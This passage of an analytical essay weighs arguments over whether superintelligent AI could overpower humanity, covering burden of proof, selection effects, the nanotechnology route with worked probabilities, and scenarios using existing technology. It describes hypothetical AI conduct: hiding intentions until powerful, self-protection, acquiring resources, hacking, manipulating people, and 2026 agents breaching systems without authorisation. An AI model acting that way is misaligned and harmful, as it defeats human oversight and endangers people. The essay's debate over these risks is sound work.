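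Yudkowsky and Soares base their high starting suspicion partly on evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people who use contraception. Barnett and colleagues think this is a bad comparison. Natural selection can only change genes, which don't store what an animal learns during its life, whereas AI training directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like raising a child. If a whole culture teaches a child that lending money at interest is wrong, the child will probably grow up to believe it. This dispute is about what an AI would want, so we can't use it to judge what an AI could do.

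The charge of unfalsifiability also applies to some optimists. A person who expects companies to go on fixing problems as they appear can count every repaired fault as a success and every other fault as one that companies haven't fixed yet. If both sides expect AIs to be mostly helpful until they are very powerful, years of mostly helpful AIs can't show which side is right. The two sides would have to name something they disagree about, such as whether AIs will break their makers' rules less often as they become more capable. Barnett and colleagues offer something like this when they say OpenAI's language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

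People who give a probability of doom have a related problem, because their figure is hard to check. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares them with John Graunt, a London merchant who went through parish death records in 1662 and found that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could check his figure by adding up the same records, but there are no records of past civilisations that built superintelligence. A forecaster's track record, as in the scored forecasts described earlier, can show whether events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, but not whether they are equally good at forecasting something that has never happened.

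The physicist Michael Nielsen, who takes the danger seriously, dislikes these probabilities for another reason. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, points out that the outcome depends on people's choices. He became frustrated when people at AI companies kept quoting their probability of doom as if it were a weather forecast, even though their own choices could change the outcome.

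### Who should prove that it is safe

In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt, and a company that wants to sell a new drug has to prove that the drug is safe enough. Societies chose these rules because they think some mistakes are worse than others, not because logic requires them. People disagree about which mistakes with AI would be worse.

It can help to ask what a warning is supposed to justify. A precaution that costs c and has a chance e of preventing a loss L is worthwhile if the probability of the danger is more than c/(eL). For example, if an accident at a chemical plant would cost €1 billion, a €1 million inspection with a 50% chance of preventing it is worthwhile if the chance of an accident is above 0.2%. If closing the plant costs €400 million and is equally effective, the chance has to be above 80%. So the owner could reasonably accept the inspection and demand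 much better evidence before closing the plant.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society better able to withstand harm. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe could agree with the milder measures and still need persuading about the drastic ones.

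If L is the death of everyone, however, the formula can justify almost any cost even when the probability is tiny. That should make believers cautious about using it, because it would work equally well for any other imagined way the world might end. Karnofsky points out that many people throughout history have claimed enormous stakes for their cause, and that most of them must be wrong. The size of the loss is a good reason to investigate a danger, but someone still has to argue that its probability isn't negligible.

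For the same reason, a claim that AI is safe needs support. Engineers don't call a bridge safe just because nobody has proved that it will fall. Even if nobody has proved that AI will kill us, there could still be a 30% chance that it will.

### Why the people who know an argument best believe it

Believers often point out that the people who have studied the arguments longest tend to accept them. The economist Philip Trammell explained why this can happen even if the arguments are bad. People who aren't impressed by the first round of arguments for an unusual claim have no reason to go on studying it, so they leave. The rest stay for a second round, which deals with their remaining objections, and so on. In the end nearly everyone who knows the subject well is a believer.

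Suppose that 1,000 people hear a mistaken argument in five rounds, and that 60% of the people at each round find it convincing and stay. 400 people leave after the first round, 240 after the second, 144 after the third, and so on. About 78 people remain after the fifth round, all of them convinced by the argument.

Those 78 people will also feel that they can answer every critic. Most first-round listeners rejected the objections of the 400 who left first, and the same happened in each later round. No single objection seems good to most of the people who know the reply. Yet 92% of the original 1,000 weren't persuaded, and if all of them had been made to listen to all five rounds, most might have remained unconvinced.

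Trammell shows that agreement among people who chose to study an argument is weaker evidence than it looks, because they would probably agree with each other whether they were right or wrong. This doesn't show that the believers are wrong. Most people who study evolutionary biology for years accept evolution, and they are right to.

Sceptics have a selection problem too. People who stop listening after the first few arguments may never hear the best ones, and can easily conclude that there aren't any. Most respondents to Field's survey, for example, didn't know what instrumental convergence was, and the short passages Field used were only an introduction to the arguments. A fairer test is to choose people regardless of their interest in the subject, give them all the arguments, and see whether they change their minds.

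### The dilemma of detail

People who warn about superintelligence are soon asked how it would cause harm. Replying that it would find a way sounds like an appeal to magic, but describing a particular way sounds like science fiction, and listeners can reject the whole story over one implausible detail.

Critics commonly complain that the arguments for AI risk are too abstract or too fantastic. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who studies AI risk, said in 2019 that the arguments often rested on fuzzy concepts such as "optimization power" and on toy examples, and that many AI researchers who encountered them found them implausible. José Luis Ricón quotes this in his essay *Set Sail For Fail?*, which also quotes Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario as something that sounds preposterous to many people.

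The phrase "diamondoid bacteria", Yudkowsky's name for the tiny machines in his scenario, shows how a detail can backfire. titotal found no matches for it in Google Scholar and only a few elsewhere, all of which led back to Yudkowsky. A reader who did the same search might conclude that Yudkowsky had invented the science as well as the name. Torres, the former defender of the subject, has cited the phrase as a reason for dismissing AI risk and called it "patently ridiculous".

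Details also make a story less probable. If a story has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 26% chance (0.8⁶). The general claim that an AI would succeed somehow is at least as probable as any one story, and usually more so. But a story is easier to picture, so it may make the general claim feel more convincing. *For FAI*, a 2013 forum post, suggests that this may be why believers talk about nanotechnology so much.

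Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps can mislead sceptics as well, because the AI might take a different route if one step fails. The multiplication counts against the general claim only when every route needs the same step. To do without people, for instance, an AI would always need some way to keep its computers running.

Nielsen thinks that believers can't fully escape this dilemma, for three reasons:

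1. The most convincing argument would be a detailed and workable recipe for killing everyone, and publishing it would create the danger that it describes. An AI investor complained to him that people who warn about AI never explain convincingly how things would go wrong. Nielsen sympathises, but thinks we should be glad that they don't.
2. A really strong argument would lead people to prevent the disaster, so it would never come true. If somebody had proved in about 1940 that atomic bombs would set fire to the atmosphere, nobody would have been likely to build one.
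3. Any plan that a human being can describe in detail is a plan that a human being could think of, so it can't show what only a superintelligence could do.

The third reason is slightly too strong. A person can describe a plan that requires superhuman speed or a million workers who never sleep, even if they couldn't carry it out.

Nielsen says these difficulties exist whether the danger is real or "total baloney". A lack of detail is therefore only weak evidence against the danger, because sensible people would leave details out even if they were right. But someone with no good argument could use the same excuse, so a lack of detail can't count as evidence for the danger.

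Ricón suggests a middle position between the two complaints. He agrees that nobody could predict a superintelligence's exact moves, but thinks we can foresee the main steps. In his account, it would try to protect itself and get resources, probably at first by breaking into computers, paying people and pretending to be human. Later it would need people to take its orders, and it might build robots. This account is specific enough that readers can judge whether each step is plausible, and it doesn't depend on every detail being right.

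### A saboteur and a ship's boilers

Some readers complained that titotal's investigation of diamond machines had nothing to do with the main argument about AI. In reply, titotal said it was only meant to examine a method Yudkowsky had proposed, not to refute AI risk as a whole. Commenters argued about how much it matters when a proposed method fails.

One commenter imagined a ship's passenger, Alice, who says ten times that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When Bob, an expert on steel, explains why the boilers are fine, Alice says the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. The commenter said that she may be right, but that we should trust her a little less than before.

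Another commenter said this got the argument wrong. The argument was that a saboteur is on board, and exploding boilers were just an answer to people who asked what a saboteur could do. If the boilers are safe, the saboteur is still there. The first commenter replied that safe boilers are still some evidence that one saboteur can't sink the ship. If people had named the ten best ways to sink it and none of them worked, everyone ought to feel safer, so they should feel slightly safer when one of the ten doesn't work.

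The first commenter is right, and it is possible to work out how much safer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some route exists by which a superintelligence could overpower humanity. Suppose that, if any route exists, there is a 30% chance that molecular nanotechnology is one that works. There are then three possibilities:

- Nanotechnology works as a route: 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%.
- Some other route works but nanotechnology doesn't: 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%.
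- No route works: 50%.

If someone proves that nanotechnology can't work as a route, the first possibility is ruled out and the remaining ones total 85%. The chance that some route exists is then 35/85, or about 41%. This is about nine percentage points lower than before, so the proof weakens the case that a route exists but falls far short of refuting it.

In general, if r is the chance that some route exists and q is the chance that the named route works if any does, ruling out the named route leaves a chance of r(1 − q)/(1 − rq) that another exists. The table gives this chance for different values of q, with r = 50%.

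| Chance that nanotechnology works, if any route does | Chance of some route after ruling out nanotechnology |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |

Nanotechnology is almost a premise of the argument for someone in the last row, but only an example for someone in the first. So two people who start with different ideas about what else an AI could do can reasonably react quite differently to the same chemistry paper.

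Yudkowsky probably shouldn't be in the first row. He said in *AGI Ruin* that he uses nanotechnology because people have analysed it in unusual detail. If an example chosen as the best supported one fails, that should matter more than the failure of an example picked at random.

Nobody has ruled out nanotechnology, and evidence that only makes it look less promising has a smaller effect than ruling it out would. If the trouble researchers had with diamond was half as likely in a world where the nanotechnology route works as in one where it doesn't, it would lower the 50% to about 46%. CBN's later success with silicon would raise that figure slightly.

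### Unknown routes

Some believers think any list of routes is the wrong place to start. In an online discussion, one of them imagined a world in which a car had killed Drexler before he thought of molecular nanotechnology. People there would look at other kinds of weapons and might conclude that AI was no great threat. They would be wrong only because they had never heard of the technology they were leaving out.

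A sceptic in the same discussion replied that appeals to unknown methods must have limits, because otherwise someone could defend a fear of hostile aliens by saying that they might be hiding and have weapons we can't imagine. The believer answered that progress in computing power and neuroscience gives a reason to expect superhuman AI, whereas nothing similar suggests that aliens are on their way. That difference is real, but it supports the claim that a superintelligence may exist, and the sceptic was asking what it could do.

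A commenter on *For FAI* suggests, more modestly, that there are a dozen powerful technologies an AI might invent or make better use of, so at least one of them will probably work. If each had an independent 10% chance, the probability of at least one success would be 72% (1 − 0.9¹²). But the chances probably aren't independent, because slow experiments would delay all twelve. If the twelve always succeeded or failed together, the probability would be 10%. The true probability must be somewhere in between, and it depends largely on how much an AI could do without experiments.

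To think about unknown technology, Nielsen asks whether an all-knowing oracle would say there is a cheap and simple recipe with which one person could destroy the world. This is a question about physics and what people can already build, so answering it doesn't require imagining a godlike AI. He has asked many scientists and found that their intuitions differ enormously.

His most interesting comparison is with fire. Someone who had never seen fire would find it ludicrous that a substance could spread by itself and consume whole forests. If the air had contained much more oxygen, fire might have been a recipe for disaster. His other example is the microbes that began releasing oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago and probably poisoned much of the life around them. These examples show that matter can have dangerous properties nobody would have guessed, but not that a recipe of the kind he fears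 exists or that a superintelligence could find it.

### What the warning loses without nanotechnology

Yudkowsky and Soares say their case doesn't need nanotechnology. The fictional story in their book ends with a superintelligence that has pushed its technology close to the limits of physics. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the particular technologies speculative and say it doesn't matter how close to those limits an AI gets.

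Most of the story fits this. An AI called Sable depends on people for much of the plot, until it has enough robots and automatic factories or invents nanotechnology. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* accompanies a video that retells the story with several changes, another sign that the details aren't essential.

Nanotechnology gives more support than robots do to one part of the warning, that disaster would come quickly and with little notice. Machines that copy themselves in hours could end an AI's dependence on human industry before people understood what was happening. Robots and factories take years to build, and people would see them. An AI without nanotechnology might still win, but it would have to depend on people, or hide its intentions from them, for much longer.

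This matters for another argument in the book, that people will have only one chance to get superintelligence right. Once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, its makers can no longer correct their mistakes, and they won't have been able to test their methods on an AI that powerful. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between helpless and unstoppable. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down, but it couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend time in this middle range, where people could see what went wrong and make changes.

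If nanotechnology is out of reach, the middle range is probably longer, and their argument is stronger but still not decisive. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to young dragons, which might behave well until they were all fully grown, though Barnett and his co-authors object that nobody knows anything about raising dragons. An AI that understood its position could also behave well throughout the middle range, so a longer period would help only if people could tell whether the AI was really well-behaved or was waiting until it had more power.

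### Scenarios that use existing technology

Several people who find nanotechnology implausible still worry about AI. *For FAI*, written by someone who works on new materials, compares building a nanotechnology assembler from ordinary chemicals to building Lego models by shaking the box while blindfolded. Reading about nanobots set off "every crackpot alarm" for the writer, who is nonetheless fully convinced that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the Earth by old methods, such as making friends, manipulating people and rigging elections.

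Karnofsky's version of the warning depends on the number of machines and doesn't require any of them to invent something a human couldn't. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that machines no cleverer than people could become enormously influential if the world had enough computers to run tens or hundreds of billions of them. Machines would then do most of the world's thinking, since there are only about eight billion people.

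A hundred billion AIs with no bodies would still need a way to do physical work. They might run most companies, write most software and advise most governments, but people would still be doing jobs like driving lorries. Karnofsky's scenario is therefore most convincing if people have already handed a great deal to machines because it was profitable. A sceptic could answer that people might also keep the power to take it back, at least while the machines still needed them.

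Ricón makes the most systematic attempt to remove everything that sounds like science fiction from the warning. In *Set Sail For Fail?*, he assumes that nanotechnology can do no more than biology already does, that no new discovery makes an AI radically more powerful, and that an AI can improve itself only slightly. He also assumes that it can't manipulate people better than the most skilled human con artist, and that its weapons would look familiar to today's engineers.

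He leaves the AI with the ability to think roughly a hundred times faster than people, remember everything it has read, and make better plans. He also assumes that its goal is to make the Earth uninhabitable and that it has no built-in safeguards, because he wants to find out what it could do if it tried. He concludes that such an AI would still pose plenty of risk, though less than one with the more exotic abilities.

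His argument is useful because it separates the warning from nanotechnology, the technology people find hardest to believe in. But it assumes a lot, because he defines AGI as understanding the world vastly better than people do in the areas that matter for a struggle over resources. Someone who doubts that planning brings so much power, as in the earlier discussion of chess and war, will think his definition already contains much of the conclusion.

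Ricón agrees that an AI's surroundings matter. A data centre in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and one in seventeenth-century London could do little more. He thinks the danger comes from societies where strangers can rent computers and people often know each other only through screens. He infers that people can reduce the danger by making society harder to attack. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar, although they expect a much more ordinary future.

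In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) got into outside computer systems without authorisation. This makes it harder to argue that an AI would stay where its makers put it, and it supports the first of the steps Ricón foresaw. It also bears indirectly on whether an AI could gain physical power, because computers control many machines and hold the money that pays people to do things. But getting into a computer is much easier than running the industry that keeps computers working. An agent that broke into an electricity company might be able to switch off a power station, but it would still need people to repair one.
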